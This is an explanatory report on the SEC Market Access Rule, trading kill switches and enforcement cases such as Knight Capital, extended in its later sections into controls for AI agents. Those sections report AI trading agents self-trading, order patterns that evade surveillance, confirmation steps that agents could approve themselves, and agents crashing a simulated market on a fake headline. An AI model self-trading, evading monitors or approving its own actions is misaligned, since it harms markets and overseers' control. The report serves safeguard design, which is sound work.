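# The SEC Market Access Rule and Trading Kill Switches as a Model for AI Safeguards

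## What the Market Access Rule and trading kill-switch rules require

The Market Access Rule, formally Rule 15c3-5 under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, requires brokers to run automated checks on orders before those orders reach a stock exchange. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees US securities markets, adopted it in November 2010. A trading kill switch immediately stops the activity of a single firm, system or algorithm, usually by cancelling its open orders and blocking new ones. People discussing how to control AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as payments, trades or code changes with little human involvement, now cite both as precedents. The rule serves as a model for checking an agent's action before it takes effect, and the kill switch as a model for shutting an AI system down. US securities rules require the checks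 but leave the kill switch optional, while EU rules require both.

### From customer to exchange

Only registered broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves, may be members of a US stock exchange, so investors must send their orders through one. Every order arrives under a broker-dealer's market participant identifier, a code that identifies the firm to the exchange. Traditionally, a customer placed an order with a broker, whose staff or systems checked it before sending it to the exchange. The broker was legally responsible for every order sent under its identifier.

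By the late 2000s, many hedge funds and trading firms generated their orders by computer and wanted more direct access to the market. In the release that proposed the rule, the SEC (2010) described two arrangements that provided it. Under direct market access, the customer's computers produced the order, but it still passed through the broker's systems. Under sponsored access, the customer used the broker's identifier and sent orders straight to the exchange. Some sponsored orders passed through no filter at all, which the industry called "naked" or "unfiltered" access. Customers wanted it mostly for speed, since every check takes time and some strategies depend on microseconds, but they also liked the lower fees and the privacy.

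A broker that sold naked access was legally responsible for trades it might not know about and could not stop. The SEC calculated that an algorithm malfunctioning at 1,000 orders a second, with an average order of 300 shares at $20, would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million if nobody noticed for two minutes.

Real accidents were smaller but varied. In December 2005 a trader at Mizuho Securities in Tokyo meant to sell one share at 610,000 yen and instead offered 610,000 shares at one yen each. In September 2008 mistaken orders from a single participant sent Google's share price down 93 percent at one point, and Nasdaq had to cancel many of the trades. A year later the broker Southwest Securities announced a $6.3 million quarterly loss after a smaller broker trading through it far exceeded its credit limits. The exchange had sent Southwest alerts during the day, but Southwest could not act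 on them in time and the trading continued. Of the cases the SEC listed, this one is the best argument for blocking an order rather than only warning someone about it.

The proposal appeared in the Federal Register on 26 January 2010. The SEC adopted the rule on 3 November 2010 and required compliance from 14 July 2011, though it later gave brokers until 30 November 2011 to install the credit and capital thresholds and to apply the rule to bonds. The proposal came about three months before the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices fell more than 5 percent within minutes and then recovered, so the crash did not prompt it. The SEC (2010) did cite the crash in the adopting release to illustrate how fast prices can move.

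Nearly all of the 47 comment letters supported the rule's aim, and the objections were about who would bear the burden. Small brokers said that sponsored access helped them compete with large ones, and one commenter warned that the extra delay would make some small trading firms' algorithms useless. The SEC conceded that the rule might drive some small brokers to merge and might raise trading costs, but it judged that ending naked access justified these effects.

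### The rule, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph (a) defines market access as the ability to trade on an exchange or on an alternative trading system (a private venue that matches orders but is not an exchange). The definition covers a broker's trading for its own account as well as its customers' orders. Some commenters wanted the rule to cover only sponsored access, but the SEC refused, reasoning that a broker's own software can malfunction just as a customer's can.

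Under the general duty in paragraph (b), a broker with market access must establish, document and maintain a system of controls and procedures "reasonably designed" to manage the financial, regulatory and other risks of the business. The standard applies to the quality of the system, so a bad order that gets through does not by itself prove a violation. The rule contains no dollar figures. Each broker sets its own limits, because a broker that serves retail customers will need different ones from a broker that serves high-frequency traders. The SEC expects the broker to research the customer's finances and trading patterns before setting limits, and to write down its reasons.

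Paragraph (c)(1), the financial core of the rule, requires two kinds of controls. The first must reject any order that would push total exposure past a preset limit, which is a credit threshold for each customer and a capital threshold for the broker's own trading. The second must reject orders that look like mistakes because the price or size is out of range or the order seems to duplicate another. A price check would have caught the Mizuho order.

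The two parts catch different failures. Suppose a broker-dealer trading for its own account caps each order at $250,000 and sets a capital threshold of $2 million. A faulty program starts sending 100 orders a second, each to buy 10,000 shares at $20.

| Order | Value | Single-order check | Total if accepted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | $200,000 | Pass | $200,000 | Sent to exchange |
| 10th | $200,000 | Pass | $2,000,000 | Sent to exchange |
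| 11th | $200,000 | Pass | $2,200,000 | Rejected |

Each order is small enough to pass the size check, so with that check alone the program would send $1.2 billion of orders in a minute. The check on the running total stops it in about a tenth of a second. A check for duplicates might catch the same fault sooner, but it is harder to tune because many legitimate strategies send similar orders in quick succession. Commenters raised this problem, and the SEC told brokers to take each customer's trading history into account.

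The total in the table counts orders the firm has entered, whether or not they have traded. One commenter asked the SEC to count only completed trades, but the SEC declined because a fast program can build up a large exposure before the first trade reports come back. For firms whose strategies place many orders and complete few, a broker may discount open orders using a reasonable model of how many will trade, provided it keeps checking the model. The discount can let a firm exceed its limit when a program goes wrong, because a model fitted to normal days is least reliable then. If the firm in the example assumes that one open order in four will trade, each order counts for $50,000 and forty of them fit under the $2 million limit. If all forty trade before the count is updated, the firm owns $8 million of stock.

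A similar problem arises when a customer trades on several venues at once. A broker may split the customer's limit among them, but it must then assume that the customer has used the full share on every other venue. In the SEC's example, a $1,000,000 limit split across five exchanges allows $200,000 on each, and the broker may not raise one exchange's share even if another's is unused.

Paragraph (c)(2) covers legal compliance. The broker's controls must block orders that violate rules that must be satisfied before an order is entered, such as a trading halt or the conditions for short sales, and orders in securities that the customer may not trade. The broker must also restrict its trading systems to people and accounts it has approved, and ensure that surveillance staff receive reports of completed trades immediately. These requirements obliged brokers to enforce existing trading prohibitions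 automatically, as orders arrived, without creating new ones.

Paragraph (d) requires all these controls to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". The broker may buy the software from an outside company and run it on that company's premises, but only the broker may decide to change the settings. The supplier must also be independent of the customer whose orders the software checks. One commenter argued that risk technology built by customers could work just as well as a broker's own. The SEC did not dispute its quality, but objected that such a customer would in effect be policing itself. Customers may still add their own stricter limits on top of the broker's.

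Under a narrow exception, a broker may hand specific regulatory controls to a customer that is itself a registered broker-dealer and has better access to the person behind the order. One example is checking whether an investment suits that person. The broker must do this by written contract, after a thorough review. It cannot hand over the financial controls in (c)(1). It stays responsible for any controls it does hand over, and may not simply take the other firm's word that they work.

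Paragraph (e) requires the broker to review the whole system at least once a year and to fix problems promptly. The chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply and that the review took place. Some firms asked to let a compliance or risk officer sign instead. The SEC kept the duty with the chief executive because it wanted the firm's most senior person to answer for the controls.

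### What the rule leaves out

The term "kill switch" does not appear in Rule 15c3-5. Paragraph (c)(1) requires brokers to prevent bad orders "by rejecting" them, but no paragraph requires brokers to be able to cancel orders already on an exchange or turn off the program that sent them. People who cite the rule as a precedent for mandatory shutdown overlook the absence of these requirements.

After the control rejects the eleventh order in the example, the first ten are still live on the exchange and can still trade. The program also keeps running and sending orders, which the control must keep rejecting. Somebody has to notice, cancel the ten orders and switch the program off. A broker may build a kill switch for that purpose, and the SEC described the listed controls as a baseline that some firms should exceed. A firm with very fast automated trading and no quick way to stop it might well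 struggle to defend its system as reasonably designed, but under the general standard in paragraph (b), because the rule doesn't specifically require a kill switch.

A pre-trade control is an automated test that checks every order before it reaches the market, rejecting those that fail and letting the rest through. A kill switch is used after something has gone wrong. It halts all orders from a firm, system or algorithm, including acceptable ones, and a person or monitoring program must decide when to trigger it.

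A third kind of control, the circuit breaker, pauses trading for everyone, in one security or the whole market, after a large price move. In the US, a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close stops all stock trading for 15 minutes, unless the fall comes late in the afternoon. Circuit breakers respond only to price, regardless of who moved it or why, so a firm that spreads mistaken orders over enough stocks can ruin itself without triggering one. The SEC's direct response to the flash crash was to approve circuit breakers for individual stocks in June 2010.

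### Where kill switches do appear

US securities regulators have encouraged kill switches but not required them. The SEC began considering them after the trading firm Knight Capital lost hundreds of millions of dollars to runaway orders in August 2012. At an SEC roundtable on market technology that October, industry panellists discussed switches at the exchanges that would cut off a member once its exposure passed an agreed level. In September 2013, three weeks after a software failure halted trading in Nasdaq-listed stocks for about three hours, SEC chair Mary Jo White met the heads of the exchanges and asked them for a list of improvements, including kill switches.

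Nasdaq, the New York Stock Exchange and others later offered the switches as optional tools. A member can use one to have the exchange cancel its open orders and refuse new ones, but it must still meet its own duties as a broker. In 2010, some commenters had wanted the exchanges to run the pre-trade checks so that every order would be treated alike. The SEC answered that brokers could use exchange-provided controls as part of their compliance, but had to test them, keep control of the settings and remain responsible for the result.

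Article 12 ("Kill functionality") of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) requires investment firms engaged in algorithmic trading to be able, in an emergency, to cancel any or all of their open orders immediately at every venue to which they connect. This includes orders from individual traders, trading desks and clients. Firms must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order they have sent. Without this information, a firm could not stop one algorithm's orders without stopping all the others.

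Article 12 requires a firm to be able to cancel its orders but lets the firm decide how. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance on the article from the EU's securities markets authority, describes the function as essential both for the firm's risk management and for orderly markets. The article has applied since 3 January 2018, and the UK kept the same text in its own law after leaving the EU.

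EU trading venues must also have a kill switch. Article 18 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* requires a venue to be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders when the member's own systems cannot delete them and it asks the venue to do so, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after the venue or a regulator has ordered a suspension. The first case provides a backup for the firm's own switch, which may run on the same system that has just failed.

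Firms still need to check orders before they enter the market. In the preamble to Regulation 2017/589, the European Commission states that different risks call for different controls, and it asks for pre-trade limits, real-time alerts, and post-trade monitoring of market and credit risk. Article 21 is a counterpart to the US rule. It requires a firm that lets clients use its trading code to be able to monitor their orders and automatically block or cancel some of them.

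The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) nearly imposed a similar duty on US futures markets. In December 2015 it proposed Regulation Automated Trading, which called for pre-trade controls at three levels: the trading firm, the broker that clears its trades, and the exchange. The proposal also called for "order cancellation systems", in effect kill switches, that could disengage an algorithm, cancel its resting orders and block new ones. A revised version in November 2016 cut the three levels to two. Commenters still found it too prescriptive and too expensive, and they objected strongly to a provision that would have let the agency obtain trading firms' source code without a subpoena.

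The commissioners voted three to two in 2020 to withdraw the whole proposal. In a statement attached to the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020), the chairman, Heath Tarbert, argued that a fixed list of controls written in 2015 would have stayed the same while trading technology changed. The agency instead proposed three broad principles for exchanges, which it adopted that December. Exchanges must have rules to prevent, detect and mitigate disruptions from electronic trading, apply pre-trade risk controls to all electronic orders, and notify the CFTC of significant disruptions. Commissioner Brian Quintenz, who voted for the change, said that it codified what exchanges already did. Like the SEC, the CFTC thus required checks before an order enters the market but did not specifically require trading firms to have a kill switch.

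One amendment to the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) is pending. In June 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 611, which bars trading venues from executing a stock order at a worse price than another venue is displaying. The Market Access Rule mentions Rule 611 only in paragraph (b), in an exemption for brokers that forward orders from one exchange to another to comply with Rule 611. These brokers need to run only the check for erroneous orders, because each order has just passed another broker's full set of checks. The SEC's *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026) would delete the exemption for stocks, keep it for options, and leave paragraphs (c), (d) and (e) unchanged. The comment period closed on 17 August. *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* (Gayed, 2026) reports that a senior SEC official said in October that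 Rule 611 would probably be abolished in the first quarter of 2027.

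## Knight Capital and the enforcement of the rule

The SEC brought its first case under the Market Access Rule against Knight Capital Americas, a New Jersey broker-dealer that accounted for about 10 percent of trading in US-listed shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, a fault in Knight's software sent millions of unwanted orders to the market over 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. By then, the rule had applied to brokers for a year, and its requirement for capital thresholds for eight months, so Knight already had a legal duty to install the controls that would have stopped the accident.

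### The morning of 1 August 2012

The fault was in Knight's order router, a program that took a customer's order (the "parent") and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges until the parent was filled. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the SEC's settlement order, traces the fault to 2003, when Knight stopped using a router function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. When Power Peg was in use, a counter added up the shares traded and stopped the child orders once the parent was filled. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg would keep sending child orders indefinitely if anything switched it on.

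In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange program for retail orders, due to open on 1 August. Its new router code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. This was safe only if the old code had been removed from every server. Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second review.

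From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, some early orders caused Knight's system to send automated emails that named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". The system sent 97 of them to a group of staff before the market opened at 9:30. The emails could have warned Knight of the problem, but they were not designed as alerts, staff did not generally read them, and nobody acted on them.

When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused flag switched on Power Peg, which sent child orders continuously. Another part of Knight's system registered that the parent orders were full, but it did not pass the information to the router. From 212 customer orders the router produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. (In its press release the SEC (2013) described the 4 million as orders, but the settlement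 order counts them as completed trades.)

Knight's technology staff looked for the fault while the router kept sending orders. In one attempt at a repair, they uninstalled the new code from the seven servers that had it, since undoing a recent change is a sensible first response to many software faults. But the new code was working correctly, and removing it caused incoming orders to activate Power Peg on those seven servers too.

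When the orders stopped, Knight owned about $3.5 billion of unwanted stock in 80 companies and had sold short about $3.15 billion in 74 others, so it owed shares it did not have. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half the volume and the price moved by more than 10 percent, so other investors also traded at distorted prices.

### What Knight lacked

The SEC charged Knight under three paragraphs of the rule.

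| Failure | Paragraph of Rule 15c3-5 |
|---|---|
| No adequate check on orders as they left the router | (c)(1), erroneous orders |
| No automatic stop when the firm passed a capital threshold | (c)(1), capital thresholds |
| No second check on new code and no retest of old code | (b), general duty |
| No guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system | (b), general duty |
| Incomplete written description of the controls | (b), records |
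| Reviews that did not consider a router malfunction | (e), annual review |
| Chief executive's certificate with the wrong wording | (e), certification |

Knight had controls against erroneous orders, but most of them checked orders on their way into the router, and the fault arose inside it. Comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it would have exposed the problem. The router's own price limit did not apply to the 212 orders because they arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction.

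Knight's main risk monitoring tool, PMON, displayed positions after the trades had happened and could not block orders. Senior staff watching it at the opening saw a large position building up, but PMON raised no alarm and did not show the limits, so viewers had to know them already. It also lagged when trading was heavy and showed inaccurate figures that morning.

The position built up in an account that Knight used for, among other things, trades its systems could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked the limit to any automatic stop. Knight's final positions, long and short together, came to $6.65 billion, an average of about $2.5 million a second over 45 minutes. At that rate, a linked limit would have stopped trading in less than a second. Trading may well have been slower while only one server was faulty, but even at a tenth of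 the average rate, the limit would have stopped it in about eight seconds.

A firm of Knight's size would have needed a firm-wide limit far above $2 million to run its whole business. If the limit had been $500 million, Knight would have reached it in under three and a half minutes at the average rate at which it accumulated positions. It eventually lost about 7 percent of the value of its positions, which on $500 million would be $35 million. Even a loose limit would have avoided most of the damage, provided it was connected to the flow of orders.

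The SEC also found that Knight had no procedures for halting the router when it behaved abnormally, and that its technology staff needed clear guidance "as to when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market". The SEC based this requirement on the general duty in paragraph (b), in effect requiring firms to be able to halt trading under a rule that mentions only rejecting orders. Knight already shut down some of one trading group's strategies automatically when they passed their profit-and-loss limits, but it had nothing similar for the router.

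This reading is a limited precedent. The SEC faulted Knight for lacking guidance and procedures, but did not hold that every broker must build a kill switch. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested the interpretation.

The rule's annual review and chief executive's certificate are meant to expose weak controls, but at Knight they did not. Before the rule took effect, the compliance department listed the firm's existing controls, confirmed that they worked as intended and concluded that Knight complied. It did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011 a trading desk accidentally used test data to generate live quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether others could fail similarly. The following March the chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to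 comply, when the rule required him to certify that the controls did comply. The SEC accepted that the wording was accidental. The more serious problem was that he and eight senior employees who signed supporting statements all believed the firm was compliant.

Knight agreed in October 2013 to pay a $12 million penalty, less than 3 percent of its losses from the accident. It also had to hire an independent consultant to review how it developed and installed software, how it linked capital thresholds to orders, and how it responded to incidents. Knight could propose alternatives to the consultant's recommendations but had to accept the originals if the two could not agree. The consultant then had to certify the repaired controls and return within 180 days to check that they were working. These conditions were probably more useful than the fine for a regulator trying to change how a firm runs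 its systems.

### Later cases

On 20 August 2013, a year after Knight's accident, a configuration error in new software at Goldman Sachs turned options orders that should have stayed inactive into live orders priced at $1. Goldman sent about 16,000 of them to exchanges in less than an hour. It had automatic blocks that stopped outgoing messages when they came too fast, but the SEC (2015) found that an employee had lifted several of these blocks that day, and that the staff responsible for them did not fully understand the firm's policy on their use. Goldman lost $38 million. According to the SEC figures in The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015), it could have lost as much as $500 million if the exchanges had not cancelled or repriced many of the trades.

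The SEC also found a weakness unrelated to the accident. Goldman calculated only every 30 minutes how much of its capital threshold it had used, and had no automatic way to shut off orders if it went over. At Knight's average rate, a faulty program could build up about $4.4 billion of positions between calculations. Goldman paid a $7 million penalty.

Merrill Lynch's checks ran automatically, but their limits were too high to stop anything. The SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) gives the example of a stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, for which Merrill allowed single orders of up to 5 million shares, or more than 60 days' trading. Some strategies had limits of 25 million shares, which Merrill cut to 50,000 after the investigation began. Merrill's orders disrupted the market at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014,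 and in two cases briefly drove a company's share price down by 99 percent. The $12.5 million penalty was the largest the SEC had imposed under the rule. Because the rule lets each broker set its own limits, a firm can install every required control and still have no effective protection.

The UK's case against Citigroup, brought under rules with a similar purpose, shows the weakness of a control that depends on someone reading a warning. On 2 May 2022 a trader in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but typed the value into the quantity field, creating a basket worth $444 billion. Traders could override the soft blocks in Citigroup's order system but not the hard blocks. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the UK's supervisor of large financial firms, records that the basket set off 711 alerts, 65 of them hard blocks, in one pop-up window.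 Only 18 lines were visible without scrolling, and the trader overrode all the soft blocks without having to read them.

The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK markets regulator, describes what happened to nearly all of the money. Hard blocks stopped $248 billion. A second window then showed the trader the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The trading algorithm immediately blocked another $7 billion and began selling the rest in small pieces, which was meant to take all day. Further automatic controls suspended orders worth $163 billion. Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares by the time the trader noticed and cancelled what was left, 14 minutes after entering the basket.

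The automatic controls and the slow selling schedule kept more than 99 percent of the basket off the market, but the sales that went through were still 24 times what the trader had intended. They coincided with a fall of just over 4 percent in a broad European share index within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The trader was able to cancel the order, but only after the index had fallen. One monitoring team failed to pass on 284 alerts. Another, whose software had filtered out most of the warnings, sent an email about 20 minutes after the cancellation.

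A hard block on the total value of a basket would have stopped the whole order. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since May 2013, but the London desk had none. The Prudential Regulation Authority considered the failures worse because it had repeatedly warned the firm about its trading controls since 2018. The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million, after a 30 percent discount for settling.

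Blocking an order can itself create a risk, as it did in an earlier Citigroup accident described by the Prudential Regulation Authority. In May 2018 a client asked the bank to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, so that the two trades would cancel out. The exchange rejected both orders because they exceeded its size limit. Staff saw only the rejected purchase, split it in two and resubmitted the first part in time for the closing auction. They found the rejected sale after the auction had closed. Citigroup had bought 2 million shares without making the offsetting sale, and lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

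### What examiners still find

Brokers still make the mistakes seen in these cases. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, examines firms for compliance and publishes the faults it finds. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, its summary for 2026, lists limits that are too loose for the firm's business, as at Merrill, and order types that firms leave out of their price checks. Some brokers let an exchange or other trading venue set their financial thresholds, although paragraph (d) requires the broker to control them. Others raise a customer's limit during the day without recording why or making sure it comes back down. Some cannot document that they carried out the annual review.

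FINRA recommends that firms trading in the bond market use hard blocks for orders that would breach a financial threshold. If a firm uses soft blocks, FINRA advises it to have staff record why they released an order and a supervisor review the reasons. FINRA does not say how many firms have each fault it lists, so readers cannot tell from the list whether compliance is getting better or worse.

A 2026 settlement suggests that an earlier penalty does not always lead a firm to fix its controls. Nasdaq Texas, a US exchange, fined TD Securities (USA) $85,000 for weak controls at the firm and at Cowen, a broker that had merged into it. FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations* dates the failures from November 2021 to April 2026. One control checked each order against a limit of 500 percent of the stock's average daily volume, which the firm later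 cut to 30 percent. Until July 2025, the firm had no adequate system for reviewing traders' overrides of soft blocks.

In September 2023, Cowen had settled with four self-regulatory bodies over the same two weaknesses and told them it had fixed the problems or was fixing them. The exchange found that Cowen had not fixed them, according to *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures*. The combined fine, including a related matter, was $225,000, which may well be less than a firm of this kind would spend to rebuild its controls.

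### Whether the rule works

Enforcement cases are a poor measure of the rule's success because regulators mostly hear about a control when it fails. An order that a broker rejects never reaches the market and leaves no public trace. A rise in the number of cases could result from more violations or from more thorough examiners.

There is also no clean before-and-after measure of runaway orders. Orders sent through naked access before 2011 produced no broker rejections, so there is no baseline for later ones. Other protections arrived around the same time, including circuit breakers for individual stocks and, later, optional kill switches at exchanges, so the rule is only one possible cause of any drop in accidents.

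The cases themselves provide the best evidence that pre-trade controls work. At Citigroup, hard blocks stopped $248 billion of a mistaken order, while the trader dismissed every warning that could be dismissed. At Knight, the arithmetic leaves little doubt that a limit connected to order entry would have prevented most of the loss. The evidence that a legal mandate produces good controls is weaker. Knight, Goldman and Merrill were all subject to the rule when their accidents happened, and all three had some of the controls it required. The problems were where the firms placed those controls, how they set them and who could turn them off, which an inventory of controls can easily miss.

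Fines probably add little to the incentive firms already have to avoid losses like Knight's. The six penalties listed in the SEC's Merrill announcement total about $43 million, less than a tenth of what Knight lost in 45 minutes. One of the six was for the practice the rule was written to end. The Star reported that Wedbush Securities paid $2.44 million and admitted wrongdoing after giving market access to thousands of traders whom the SEC called "essentially anonymous".

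*Unfiltered market access and liquidity* (Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues, 2021) measured how the rule's credit and capital checks, which became compulsory in November 2011, affected the quality of trading. The checks slowed orders and drove some speed-dependent strategies out of the market, much as one commenter had warned the SEC in 2010. But the delay gave dealers more time to update their prices before faster traders could take advantage of old ones. Dealers lost less to those traders and passed the whole saving on to other investors through lower trading costs. This is good evidence against the objection that pre-trade checks must make markets work worse, though the study did not measure how many accidents the checks prevented.

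## Checks before action as a model for AI agents

The Market Access Rule already covers AI agents that trade through a US broker, because it applies to every order a broker-dealer sends to an exchange, whether a person or a program produced it. Some writers on AI therefore ask how brokers and developers should apply the rule to trading agents. Others want to copy its design for agents that pay bills, write code or send email, which the rule does not cover, though nearly all the evidence about the design comes from trading.

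### Agents that trade

By September 2026, Robinhood, a US retail broker, had reported more than 150,000 accounts traded by AI agents (Wang and Saxena, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, 2026). Customers can bring agents "from anywhere", according to Security Magazine, so the broker does not choose the AI model behind an order. In June, eight Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee published a letter asking the SEC whether existing law is enough and what brokers and AI developers should each be responsible for (Orrick, *Democratic lawmakers press SEC on broker-dealer and AI developer responsibilities*, 2026).

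In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, Aldridge, An and colleagues (2026) list Rule 15c3-5 among the rules they consider inadequate because such rules assume fixed strategies under close human supervision. This criticism only partly applies to Rule 15c3-5. A capital threshold is checked against the dollar value of orders, so it works the same way whether the program sending them follows a fixed strategy or changes strategy every hour. Changes in an agent's strategy matter more when the broker sets the threshold, because the SEC expects the broker to study the customer's trading patterns first, and an agent's past trading may not reliably predict its future trading.

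*Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026), a study of agents that trade options, cites the rule as a duty brokers already have and proposes further controls. Ordinary code that the model could not rewrite would sit between the model and the broker and set the position size, the largest loss per trade and the largest loss per day. Some orders would also need an approval that the agent cannot grant itself. Seven of the systems in the study had a confirmation step that the agent could complete on its own.

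Options also show that an order's price can be a bad measure of its risk. Someone who sells a call option collects a small sum now but may owe an unlimited amount if the share price rises. The study's solution is to restrict agents' accounts to combinations of options with a known maximum loss, so that a check can use that figure.

Developers have mostly left such limits for others to add. Wang and Saxena examined the released code of seven academic trading agents and found that none had a stop-loss or position limit outside the language model. None of the releases could send real orders, so a firm using one would have to add that ability and could add limits at the same time. In the same study, three language models each sold their whole position after reading one fake headline. In a simulated market with 400 such agents, the headline caused a crash in every run, and the circuit breaker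 for individual stocks never triggered. Hard loss limits outside the model prevented the crash, and so did automatic halts. If real markets behave similarly, limits on each agent can prevent harm that agents cause only collectively.

### What the checks stop and what they cost

*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) measured both in a simulated exchange. Two of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, were given legitimate jobs over 1,680 sessions. In some sessions, the agent had to buy 40 lots (units) of a stock cheaply. In others, it worked as a market maker, offering both to buy and to sell. Each session lasted 12 simulated minutes, and the agent made a decision every minute.

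The researchers tried two sets of pre-trade controls. A per-order gate rejected any order more than twice the size other traders typically offered at the best prices. It also rejected orders that would place the agent at a third price level on one side of the market, or that would trade against the agent's own open orders. An aggregate gate added a cap on the total size of the agent's open orders on each side. Without that cap, a gate that rejects one order for 60 lots will accept six orders for 10 lots each at the same price.

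Neither model set off a conduct alert while buying. As a market maker with no gate, Sonnet traded with itself in 10 of 30 sessions. Adding one sentence about proper conduct to its instructions reduced this to 2 of 30, and the aggregate gate reduced it to none. The gate rejects self-trades automatically, and it rejected 16 of Sonnet's, so the zero doesn't show how the model behaved. The researchers' automated searches found order patterns that evaded their surveillance rules, so a record without alerts is weak evidence of good conduct.

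The aggregate gate reduced Sonnet's two-sided trading by about 15 percent. Of Sonnet's 89 rejected orders, 63 broke the limit on price levels and only 9 broke the cap on total open orders, so closing the order-splitting loophole accounted for little of the reduction. In a separate test with scripted traders, a cap half as large shut out a large market maker almost completely.

Every session, even those described as having no gate, also limited the agent's worst-case position. TradeGauntlet therefore does not test the rule's capital thresholds, the control that Knight most needed. Nandi and colleagues acknowledge that the rule does not prescribe their caps on open orders.

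### The Lean-Agent Protocol

*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) makes a much stronger claim for pre-trade controls. It describes the Lean-Agent Protocol, which would require a mathematical proof that each trade is within the firm's limits. A compliance officer writes a limit in English, and an AI model called Aristotle translates it into Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. When the agent proposes a trade, the protocol's gateway reads the trade's size and the firm's available capital, then uses Lean to try to prove that the trade satisfies every stored limit. The trade goes ahead if Lean finds a proof; otherwise, the gateway blocks it.

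Blocking any action that cannot be proved compliant is a sound default. Rashie also claims that regulators would have proof that erroneous orders "cannot physically reach the market", but the proof covers only the limits somebody wrote down, in the form Aristotle gave them. An order to buy 1,000 shares of the wrong company may satisfy every limit and still be erroneous.

A limit that looks correct can still be mistranslated. Rashie's example is "Do not execute trades exceeding 10% of the firm's available daily capital." Suppose the firm has $20 million. The officer may mean that the day's trades must not exceed $2 million in total. Aristotle could reasonably translate the sentence as a limit on each trade, with available capital recalculated after every purchase. Seven trades at the maximum would then spend about $10.4 million, and Lean would prove all seven compliant.

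Lean can reject a translation that contradicts itself, but it cannot detect a consistent translation that means something the officer did not intend. Rashie calls the translation the system's main vulnerability and suggests a fixed table matching financial terms to Lean symbols. The survey *Agentic Trading* (2026) raises the same concern about using language models to write risk limits, because they add unpredictability to a layer that is supposed to be predictable. Rashie's system also relies on a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, to contain any failure. The sandbox would not contain a wrongly approved trade, because the gateway sends approved trades out.

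Rashie reports no test of the protocol's accuracy or speed. The 5-microsecond figure for each check comes from Amazon's tests of Cedar, a language for writing access permissions. A line of ordinary code would enforce a simple spending limit just as well. Formal proof could be more useful where many rules interact. For example, Amazon proved that in Cedar a rule forbidding an action always overrides one permitting it.

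The Market Access Rule requires controls "reasonably designed" to manage risk, not certainty. Its requirement of "exclusive control" concerns who may change the settings, not error rates, so Rashie is mistaken in arguing that a filter that stops 99.9 percent of bad trades would fail it. Rashie also claims that the paper satisfies 2011 guidance to US banks on model risk. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026) points out that the Federal Reserve's 2026 revision excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance's scope.

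The paper also wrongly presents the rule as a response to failures that include Knight's. Knight's accident happened almost two years after the SEC adopted the rule, and the firm was already subject to it. This weakens the case for relying only on checks before action. The customer orders that set off the accident were valid, so a proof check before they entered the router would have approved them all.

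### From trades to other actions

In a May 2026 post, *High Frequency Trading and Lessons for Agentic AI*, the security practitioner Phil Venables mapped the controls used in high-frequency trading to automated risk management and deterministic guardrails (fixed rules that always give the same answer) for AI agents, according to o16g's news digest *Agent Infrastructure* (2026). In July, Singapore's financial regulator and a group of banks and technology firms released a white paper with a similar design for agents across finance. It proposes gates that check each action against a mandate set in advance, according to AI Agent Store's *Weekly signal* (2026).

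The case for extending the design to agents in general depends on four premises.

| Premise | In trading | Counterpart for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Harm passes through a gate that one accountable firm controls | The broker's connection to the exchange | A gateway that holds the agent's passwords and payment credentials |
| Software can reduce each action to quantities and check them in advance | Price, size and total exposure | Spending caps, tool permissions and cumulative limits |
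| The check is independent of the system it checks, and as fast | Controls that only the broker can change | Fixed code that the agent cannot edit or override |
| A named person answers for the check | The chief executive's annual certificate | Sign-off by an executive of the company using the agent |

US law creates a single checkpoint for trading by making investors go through a broker-dealer. Bank payments have a similar checkpoint. A company can build one for its own agents by keeping passwords in a separate program and making the agent ask that program to act. If it instead gives the agent an employee's password, the agent acts in the company's name without any checks, which recreates naked access.

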